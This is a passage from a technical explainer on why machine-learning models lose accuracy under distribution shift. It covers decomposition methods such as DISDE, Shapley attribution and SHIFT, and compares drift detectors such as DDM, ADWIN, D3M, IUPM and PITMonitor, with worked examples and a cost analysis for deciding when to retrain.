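Cai and colleagues also used DISDE on FMoW, the satellite-image task from WILDS, to find out why DANN, a method designed to cope with distribution shift, had failed to help. DANN trains a neural network so that its internal features look alike for images from the two periods. The researchers gave the period classifier each network's last layer of features instead of the raw images.

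| Training method | First term (features) | Middle term (outcomes) | Last term (features) | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 | 7.40 |
| DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 | 7.03 |

DANN did what its designers intended, since changed features accounted for 1.74 points of the loss instead of 7.44. But changed outcomes accounted for 5.29 points instead of almost nothing, and DANN was no more accurate on the later images. Making the features look alike probably removed details that helped to identify the buildings and land.

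Both analyses used the same images and labels, so the change in the data was the same in both. The middle term measures how much outcomes changed given a particular set of features, and its value can be very different for another set.

The standard network's middle term was about zero, but retraining with recent images recovered about two thirds of the drop in the WILDS comparison. The removable error probably came from unfamiliar inputs, so this case is the opposite of the noise problem in the two-group example.

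### Comparisons between places and over time

Changed outcomes seem to explain most large drops in accuracy when a tabular model is used in a new place. Liu and colleagues applied DISDE to 169 pairs of datasets where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of these pairs, changed outcomes accounted for over half of the drop. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) used their software package, WhyShift, to divide drops on other tabular tasks.

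The pattern for places may not hold for changes over time. In Liu and colleagues' example of a change over time, the accuracy of a model that predicts who has public health insurance fell by 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and changed outcomes accounted for only 13% of the fall. This is a single example, so it can't show what is typical.

### Finding the variables responsible

DISDE doesn't show which inputs matter. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that does. It first splits the performance drop into three parts, in a fixed order: changes in baseline variables such as age and sex, in the other inputs given those variables, and in outcomes. It then divides the second and third parts among the non-baseline variables.

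To calculate the shares, the method measures how well changes in only certain variables would reproduce the pattern of accuracy changes across different kinds of case. A variable's share is its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the sets of variables it could join. Each share has a confidence interval. In simulations, the intervals for the main terms approached their intended 90% coverage as samples grew, while those from a simpler estimator did not.

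In one case study, a model trained on a hospital's general patients predicted which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Its accuracy fell from 70% to 53% on patients with heart failure, mainly because of changed inputs. Comparing averages would have helped little, because nearly every variable differed significantly between the two groups. The new method attributed the largest shares of the drop to two diagnoses, drug-induced or toxic conditions and mental and substance use disorders in remission. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible, since over 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. The confidence intervals left it unclear which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

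In the second case study, on public health insurance, a neural network trained in Nebraska was 84% accurate there and 66% accurate in Louisiana. Changed outcomes were the main cause of the drop, and annual income accounted for by far the largest share of their effect, perhaps because the cost of living differs between the two states.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether this ranking helped improve the model. They revised the model using the top one to eight variables from their ranking, and did the same with a simpler ranking based on a random forest. The differences in AUC between the two versions ranged from −0.002 to 0.007, so the more elaborate ranking added little.

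### Finding the cases affected

A small average drop in performance can hide a large drop in some group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method for finding such groups with two rounds of tests. The analyst first chooses the smallest group and the smallest drop worth acting on. The first round tests whether changed inputs or changed outcomes caused a drop larger than the chosen minimum in any sufficiently large group. The second tests whether a change in a few variables could explain that drop.

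SHIFT finds a candidate group in one part of the data and tests it in another, so a chance pattern in the first part is unlikely to pass the test. It also defines groups only by their inputs, which avoids the problem in the insurance-claims study, where the subgroup search could use the outcome to define the group.

The second round flags every candidate explanation that the data don't rule out, so a long list of flagged variables may simply mean that there were too few cases. The first round can miss real changes. In a simulation with 8,000 cases on each side, it detected a change in one group's outcomes 56% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for the two standard tests. A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that no group was affected.

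Singh and colleagues studied a readmission model that moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. Average accuracy fell by 6.1 points, but in a group that made up 41.8% of the new patients, changed inputs were associated with a fall of 15.4 points. The number of emergency visits explained both the changed inputs and the changed outcomes better than any other variable. The two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently, so the remedy was to repair the data, as it was for the broken database join in the first section. After the researchers did this, SHIFT no longer found a significant drop from changed inputs in any group.

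They also studied insurance predictions in Nebraska and Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average, and by 19.4 points in a group that made up half of the Louisiana data. The next table compares two ways of updating the model.

| Model | AUC × 100 in Louisiana | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 | 67.0–71.4 |
| Retrained for everyone | 73.0 | 71.0–75.0 |
| Updated only for the affected group, using demographic variables | 74.8 | 72.8–76.8 |

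Both updates helped, but their intervals overlap, so the extra 1.8 points are weak evidence for targeting. A paired test on the same people might be more conclusive.

SHIFT pointed to demographic variables in this task, whereas Feng and colleagues' method pointed to income. The methods may not disagree, because Feng and colleagues treated age, sex and race as baseline variables, so their ranking couldn't include those variables. Both methods also change the inputs before the outcomes, so their results depend on that order.

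### When the periods barely overlap

If no input occurs in both periods, DISDE's shared distribution doesn't exist. This happens in the first section's example of a straight-line rule, where one input changes sign between the periods. If a few inputs overlap, the calculation works, but the middle term describes only those cases. The changed-inputs terms then include most of the drop, even if outcomes for the new cases follow different rules. Feng and colleagues' method needs even more overlap, because it must estimate the earlier loss for every kind of later case.

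*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) shows how to measure this limitation. One classifier predicts the period from the inputs, and another predicts it from the inputs and the outcome. The difference between their log losses on new cases measures how much the outcome helps predict the period once the inputs are known. The outcome doesn't help if outcomes for the same inputs haven't changed between periods.

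With equal samples, guessing the period at random gives a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693, so

information from inputs + extra information from outcomes ≤ 0.693

In the two-group example, the two amounts are 0.024 and 0.007, so there is plenty of room to detect changed outcomes. If the inputs alone provided 0.65, the outcomes could add at most 0.04 even if every outcome had reversed, so a small contribution from the outcomes would be inconclusive.

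Oda's measure complements DISDE because it can detect changed outcomes that leave the loss the same, such as the fall in B's probability from 0.5 to 0.3. But it doesn't show how much any change raises the loss.

Oda also tested a comparison much like the controlled gap, in which models trained on two datasets are each scored on the other's data. As the inputs became more different and the outcomes stayed unchanged, this gap grew from 0.001 to 0.346, while Oda's measure stayed within 0.002 of zero. Oda rightly regards the gap as a false sign of changed outcomes. But for someone deciding whether to retrain, it is real error that a new model could remove.

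### Checking the period classifier

A poor period classifier can reverse DISDE's conclusion. If the classifier has learned nothing and returns 0.5 for every case, all the weights are equal. The weighted samples then match the original ones, and both changed-inputs terms are zero. In the two-group example, the whole rise of 0.080 would appear as changed outcomes.

An overfitted classifier causes the opposite problem. If it has memorised which period each case came from, it gives almost every case a weight near zero, so the periods seem to have nothing in common. Cai and colleagues avoid this by dividing the data into parts and weighting each part with a classifier trained on the others.

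They also recommend checking that the classifier's average forecast matches the actual share of later cases, that its probabilities are calibrated, and that the inputs are balanced after weighting. In the two-group example, group A should make up 72% of both weighted samples. If it made up 80% of one and 60% of the other, the weighting would have failed.

Oda's measure has a similar weakness. It can be too large if the classifier that uses only inputs misses a change in the mix of inputs, because the outcome can then substitute for the missing information and seem to have changed. It can be too small if the classifier that also uses outcomes is poor, because a real change can then go undetected. Oda proves that each classifier's excess loss limits the error in one direction, so an analyst should check the first classifier when the measure is large and the second when it is small.

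### Unrecorded variables

A change in a variable missing from the inputs appears as changed outcomes. Suppose the shares of groups A and B change as before, but each group keeps its earlier outcome probability and nobody records group membership. The model then forecasts the earlier base rate, 18%, for everyone. When the base rate rises to 26%, the squared loss rises from 0.148 to 0.199. DISDE attributes the entire rise in loss to changed outcomes, although nobody's risk has changed. If the data included group membership, DISDE would attribute any rise to changed inputs.

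Feng and colleagues list other possible causes of a large outcomes term, including differences in measurement error and in how the outcome is defined. These are another reason to check the labels first.

A missing variable can be hard to find from earlier data alone. Liu and colleagues trained a model in California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Its accuracy was 81.7% there and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. DISDE attributed 89% of the drop to changed outcomes. Adding a variable for English proficiency raised accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7%, but in California by only 0.1 percentage points, so someone choosing inputs from the California data alone would probably have left it out.

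## What automatic drift alarms respond to

The checks described so far require labels and an analyst's time, so few teams can repeat all of them every day. Many teams instead run a drift detector, software that monitors a signal and raises an alarm when it changes. What an alarm means depends mostly on which signal the detector monitors. The table shows which changes set off each kind of alarm, assuming plenty of data and no false alarms. "Noise" covers both recording errors and real unpredictability at the same inputs, and "base rate" means label shift.

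| Signal | Only noise rises | Only the base rate moves | Only the mix of inputs moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | Yes | Often | If the new mix is harder |
| Error rate within each class | Yes | No | Often |
| Inputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model's confidence, or disagreement between models | No | Sometimes | If the new mix is less certain |
| Calibration | Yes | Yes | Only if calibration varies between inputs |
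| Outcomes given inputs | Yes | Yes | No |

### Alarms based on errors

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes the usual loop. The model makes a prediction, the label arrives, and a test compares the error rate with a threshold. After an alarm, the model retrains on recent data. DDM (Drift Detection Method), which João Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, works as follows:

1. After n cases, calculate the error rate so far, p, and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/n).
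2. Store the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest.
3. Give a warning when p + s exceeds the stored p by two stored standard errors, and start saving cases.
4. Raise an alarm when it exceeds the stored p by three, retrain on the saved cases and start again.

In the earlier example of random label errors, the model is right in 90% of cases throughout, but the share of wrong labels rises from 2% to 8%, so measured error rises from 11.6% to 16.4%. If DDM's lowest point came after 1,000 cases at 11.6%, the alarm level is 0.116 + 3 × 0.0101 = 0.146, and p + s reaches it after about 900 more labels. DDM then retrains the model on the noisier labels, even though the model is as accurate as before.

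*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* notes that a new pattern must stay stable for some time before a detector can distinguish it from noise. This requirement filters out a week of unusually poor results, but not a lasting rise in noise.

ADWIN, another common detector, keeps a window of recent errors and compares older and newer parts of it, trying many split points. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, it reports a change and drops the older part. It responds to noise for the same reason DDM does. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that ADWIN limits the risk of a false alarm within one window, but not over an endless stream.

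A change in the base rate can also set off these alarms. The earlier model, which flags 80% of positives and 5% of negatives, has an error rate of 6.5% when the base rate is 10% and 8% when it is 20%. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* proposes tracking the true positive and true negative rates instead of the error rate. In its tests, error-rate detectors raised extra false alarms under label shift, but a detector with a separate memory for each class did not.

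This solves the base-rate problem but not the noise problem. If 8% of labels are wrong at random and the true base rate is 10%, the same model's measured true positive rate falls from 80% to 47%, because nearly half of the recorded positives are really negatives. When a class is rare, a window may also contain no positives, which leaves the true positive rate undefined. At a base rate of 1%, a window of 100 cases has a 37% chance of this. Software that records the undefined rate as 0 or 1 puts an artificial jump in the chart.

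### Alarms based on inputs

When labels arrive late, teams often compare inputs instead. A common measure in finance is the population stability index, which adds up (q − p) ln(q/p) over all kinds of input, where p and q are the earlier and later shares. According to Solozobov, firms typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift. In the two-group example the index is

(0.6 − 0.8) ln(0.6/0.8) + (0.4 − 0.2) ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.196

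so there would be no alarm, although the loss rose by two thirds. The change in group A's outcomes has no effect on the index at all.

More advanced input detectors have the same limitation. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) explains that without labels, a detector can find a change in outcomes only if the inputs change too. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested a D3-style detector, which trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. It detected a change in inputs within 1,000 cases but missed every change that affected only outcomes.

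Solozobov found the same on about 590,000 card transactions with artificially added drift. A combination of label-free indicators detected every case in which the inputs changed, whether or not the outcomes also changed, but none in which only the outcomes changed. This gap is serious in fraud detection because fraudsters try to make their transactions look ordinary.

### Estimates based on confidence

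A model's forecasts can also provide an estimate of its accuracy without labels. The simplest estimate is the average probability that the model gives to its predicted class. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) describes two refinements. One adds the change in average confidence to the earlier accuracy. The other sets a confidence cut-off using earlier labelled cases, then uses the share of new cases above it as the estimate.

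All three assume that confidence still means what it did in the earlier period. In the two-group example, the model's confidence is 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, so the simplest estimate gives these results:

| Change | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% |
| More B cases | 74% | 74% |
| A's outcomes become less predictable | 82% | 74% |
| Both | 74% | 68% |

Accuracy drops by the same amount in the second and third rows, but the estimate reflects only the drop caused by the mix of cases. It would also miss a drop caused by recording errors. Solozobov describes the same weakness in CBPE, a widely used open-source method that typically overestimates performance after outcomes change.

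A model's confidence can also be wrong for unfamiliar inputs. When Koebler and colleagues gradually rotated handwritten digits by 180 degrees, the three estimates were off by 48 to 52 percentage points on average.

### Disagreement between models

D3M, a monitor by Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, uses disagreement instead of average confidence:

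1. Train a neural network whose last layer has a range of plausible weights, so that it can produce many slightly different sets of predictions.
2. Draw many small samples of held-out earlier cases. For each sample, record the highest rate at which any set of predictions disagrees with the main one.
3. Calculate the same figure for a sample of new cases, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the earlier figures.

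After deployment, D3M needs neither labels nor the training data. Its mathematical guarantees assume that every input has one correct label and that the rule for assigning it hasn't changed. Under those assumptions there is no irreducible error, so any rise in error comes from the model. If label noise rises while the inputs stay the same, the disagreement figures don't change, and D3M raises alarms only at its false-alarm rate.

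D3M can respond when uncertain inputs become more common, because it draws predictions at random from the forecast probabilities. In the two-group example, average disagreement with the main prediction would rise from 18% to 26% as B cases became more common, if we ignore the range of weights and any adjustment to the probabilities. That rise could set off an alarm even though the model's forecasts for B are exactly right.

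Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where accuracy was known to fall. With 50 unlabelled cases and a 10% false-alarm limit, it detected the fall 69% of the time for heart-disease patients at other hospitals, 74% for a new set of small photographs and 99% for tumour images from a new hospital. An older method, Detectron, had detection rates of 82%, 83% and 96%, but it needs the training data. D3M's detection rate for heart disease had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs, so samples of 50 may be too small for that dataset.

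D3M also monitored a model that predicted death within 14 days of hospital admission. The model's performance hardly changed in the years after 2018, and D3M raised few alarms. When a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was given increasingly different age groups, its performance fell and D3M detected the drop. That alarm could mean either that the model was unsuited to other ages or that deaths at those ages are harder to predict.

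### Carrying old labels forward

Koebler and colleagues designed their method, IUPM, for gradual change. It pairs the cases in each unlabelled batch with cases in the previous batch, keeping the total distance between pairs as small as possible. It then follows the pairs back to the last labelled batch to estimate a label, or a mixture of labels, for each new case, and scores the model against these estimates.

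The key assumption is that similar cases in neighbouring periods have similar outcomes. Even when this holds, the largest possible error grows with every step. If noise suddenly rises at the same inputs, the assumption fails without any visible sign, because the new cases are still assigned the old labels.

Another problem is that the pairing gives every old case equal weight, so the inherited labels keep the old base rate however the inputs change. In the two-group example, half of the later B cases would have to inherit labels from A. If the model predicted "negative" for everyone, its estimated accuracy would stay at 82% even after the increase in B cases had lowered its actual accuracy to 74%.

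IUPM often did well when change was gradual. Its average error on the rotating digits was 9.9 points. In another test, a model learned to classify students' gender from school yearbook portraits taken in 1930–1934. The model's accuracy dropped sharply after 1966, perhaps because men's hairstyles came to resemble those of women in the 1930s. IUPM, starting from labels for 1935, was the only method tested that followed the drop. But it was off by about 30 points on one artificial dataset of rotating clusters.

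IUPM can request true labels when the inherited labels conflict. In the experiments on artificial data, once its uncertainty passed a fixed limit, the researchers supplied true labels for the most uncertain half of the batch. This cut the error on the rotating clusters to about 3 points. On another artificial dataset, a neural network reached about the same accuracy after 10 rounds of this labelling as after 23 rounds with randomly chosen cases. But noise that doesn't change the inputs doesn't make the inherited labels conflict more, so it wouldn't trigger a request.

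### Adding a few true labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones from a second model. Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the synthetic labels on 12% of a large unlabelled sample. On a small labelled sample, it disagrees with the true labels on 15% of cases and with the synthetic ones on 11%. The estimated error is

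12% + (15% − 11%) = 16%

The correction makes the estimate right on average however poor the second model is, though a better model makes it more precise. The monitor raises an alarm when the average loss since monitoring began is clearly above its original level plus a tolerance. Its limit on false alarms holds however often someone checks.

In one experiment, researchers slowly added visual noise to images while the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true average loss crossed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a version that used only true labels. A version that used no labels never raised an alarm. The settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm.

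In another experiment, the researchers monitored a small language model and, from step 200, gave it questions that a larger model had also failed to answer. The average loss crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500. The alarm was correct because the loss had risen, but it was not evidence that retraining would help, since the larger model had failed on the same questions. This monitor responds to the total loss, which includes noise.

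An alarm that averages the loss over the whole monitoring period reacts slowly to recent changes. If the loss stays normal for a year and then rises by twice the tolerance, the average takes another year to cross the limit. A team that wants to catch recent changes should restart the average regularly and allow for the extra false alarms this causes.

### Changes in calibration

PITMonitor, by Farran, responds to changes in how well forecasts match outcomes. For each numerical outcome, it calculates the probability that the model had given to a value that low or lower. If the forecasts are correct, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Before ranking each new probability among the earlier ones, PITMonitor uses past ranks to place an imaginary bet on where it will fall. If nothing has changed, the bets gain nothing on average, and the chance that the winnings ever reach the alarm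 level is at most 5%.

PITMonitor responds to a rise in noise, but not to a change in the mix of cases if the forecasts are correct for every kind of input. If the spread of outcomes around normally distributed forecasts grows by half, the share outside the forecast's central 90% range rises from 10% to 27%. PITMonitor therefore responds to the kind of change that confidence-based estimates miss.

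It still can't separate noise from a model that has become wrong. After an alarm, too many figures near 0 and 1 mean that outcomes are more scattered than forecast. More noise would cause this, but so would a model whose forecasts are now too high for half the cases and too low for the rest. An improvement in calibration can also set off the alarm.

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after. It gave a false alarm in 3.8% of runs and detected the change in the other 96.2%. ADWIN gave false alarms in only 0.9% of runs, and it needed 27 cases to detect a sudden change, compared with 77 for PITMonitor. When the change began in a small part of the input space, ADWIN needed 115 cases and PITMonitor needed 1,919. PITMonitor's advantages are that its false-alarm guarantee holds over an unlimited period and that it can detect overconfidence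 that leaves the error rate unchanged.

### A monitor that names the type of drift

Oda's monitor applies the two-classifier measure from the previous section to a stream of data. It reports "real" drift if the outcome adds enough information about the period, and "virtual" drift if only the inputs have changed. If the inputs almost completely separate the periods, it reports that they can't be compared.

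The main test used four kinds of simulated stream, with ten runs of each. In two kinds the rule linking inputs to labels changed, in one only the inputs changed, and in one nothing changed. The monitor made no mistakes, although with only 40 runs its true error rate could be as high as about 9%. It needed 500 to 1,650 cases to detect a change. With default settings, DDM gave false alarms in 65% of runs.

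Neither these streams nor the paper's test on real insect data had a change in noise alone. Yet Oda defines real drift as any change in outcomes given inputs, which includes changes in noise, and recommends retraining for it. Suppose half of cases have an outcome probability of 0.1 and half 0.9, and these become 0.2 and 0.8. This is real drift by the paper's definition, but retraining can't improve accuracy because the best yes-or-no prediction for each case stays the same.

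The measure would be 0.010 here, and whether the monitor would raise an alarm depends on its threshold. In the companion paper, Oda proved that if every input has only one possible label and the mix of inputs stays the same, the measure is 0.693 times the share of cases whose label changed. This rise in noise would therefore have the same effect on the measure as reversing 1.4% of labels in a noise-free task. An easy test would be to run the monitor on streams with added label errors.

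Oda measured the value of identifying the type of drift. Retraining, which used 2,000 labels each time, raised accuracy from 60% to 86% on one of the streams where the relationship between inputs and labels changed. It added only 0.2 points on the stream where the inputs changed, so skipping it there saved the labels with little loss of accuracy. But skipping retraining when inputs change won't always be safe. In the satellite-image comparison, the drop in performance seemed to come from changed inputs, and retraining recovered about two thirds of it.

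### How reliable are tests of drift detectors?

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) argue in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* that tests of drift detectors are unreliable because the result depends on the model whose errors the detector follows. They ran three detectors on the same simulated stream with three models. They scored the detectors by dividing the average gap between false alarms by the detection delay, then multiplying by the share of changes detected, so higher is better.

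| Detector | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree | Adaptive Hoeffding tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 10.4 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| CUSUM | 14.2 | 40.4 | 22.9 |
| DDM | 29.6 | 1.1 | 14.4 |

DDM is the best detector with the first model and the worst with the second. Results from other papers support the criticism. The Page–Hinkley detector gave false alarms in 99.6% of Farran's runs and 13% of Oda's, while Iovine and colleagues found it one of the detectors least prone to false alarms.

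They also object that studies treat repeated alarms differently, with some ignoring a second alarm for the same change and others counting it as false. Their benchmark fixes a time window after each change, credits the first alarm in it, and ignores later ones. In tests on 16 datasets, none of the ten detectors was best on every measure, and most did worse on gradual changes than on sudden ones. ADWIN detected the most changes but was prone to false alarms, whereas DDM gave few false alarms but was slow to detect changes.

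The benchmark doesn't include a stream in which only the noise changes, so a high score on it doesn't show that a detector can ignore noise. Iovine and colleagues also claim that only a fall in performance calls for action. The colonoscopy model is a counterexample, since its score rose while it fell behind a newer model.

### From an alarm to a decision

Since no alarm separates a stale model from noisier outcomes, an alarm should start an investigation rather than retraining. A workable arrangement has four parts:

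1. Run a cheap alarm every day, on errors if labels arrive quickly and otherwise on inputs and confidence.
2. Label a small random sample every month even without an alarm, because label-free alarms miss changes in outcomes at the same inputs.
3. After an alarm, check the data feeds and label about 1,000 random recent cases under the earlier rules.
4. Score the deployed model and a reference model on those cases, and retrain only if the gap justifies the cost.

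If other recent labels are scarce, the analyst can split the 1,000 cases into five parts and score each part with a reference model trained on earlier data plus the other four parts. The sample should be random because cases chosen for their uncertainty, as in IUPM, would distort the gap unless the analyst reweighted them.

Suppose a firm has the same caseload and costs as the lender in the retraining example (50,000 cases a month, $10 per error and $9,000 to retrain), but can label any case for $2. A monthly sample of 250 labels would cost $500. If the model's earlier accuracy was 90%, one sample would usually reveal a fall of about 5 points, but detecting a fall of 2 points would take about six months of samples. If a better model could have prevented the 2-point fall, the extra errors over those six months would cost $60,000.

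An alarm that detects the change at once avoids that loss. Investigating an alarm costs $2,000 in labels, and retraining, if needed, costs $9,000, so a useful alarm saves $51,000 after paying for retraining. Investigating every alarm is worthwhile if more than about one in 25 is useful. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) describes the general trade-off, in which a lower threshold detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. At these costs, the firm can set a fairly low threshold, as long as its staff keep taking the alarms seriously.

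Retraining after every alarm would save the $2,000 cost of checking each one but waste $9,000 whenever the alarm was false. It would be cheaper only if more than 78% of alarms were useful, not counting the harm from training on bad labels.
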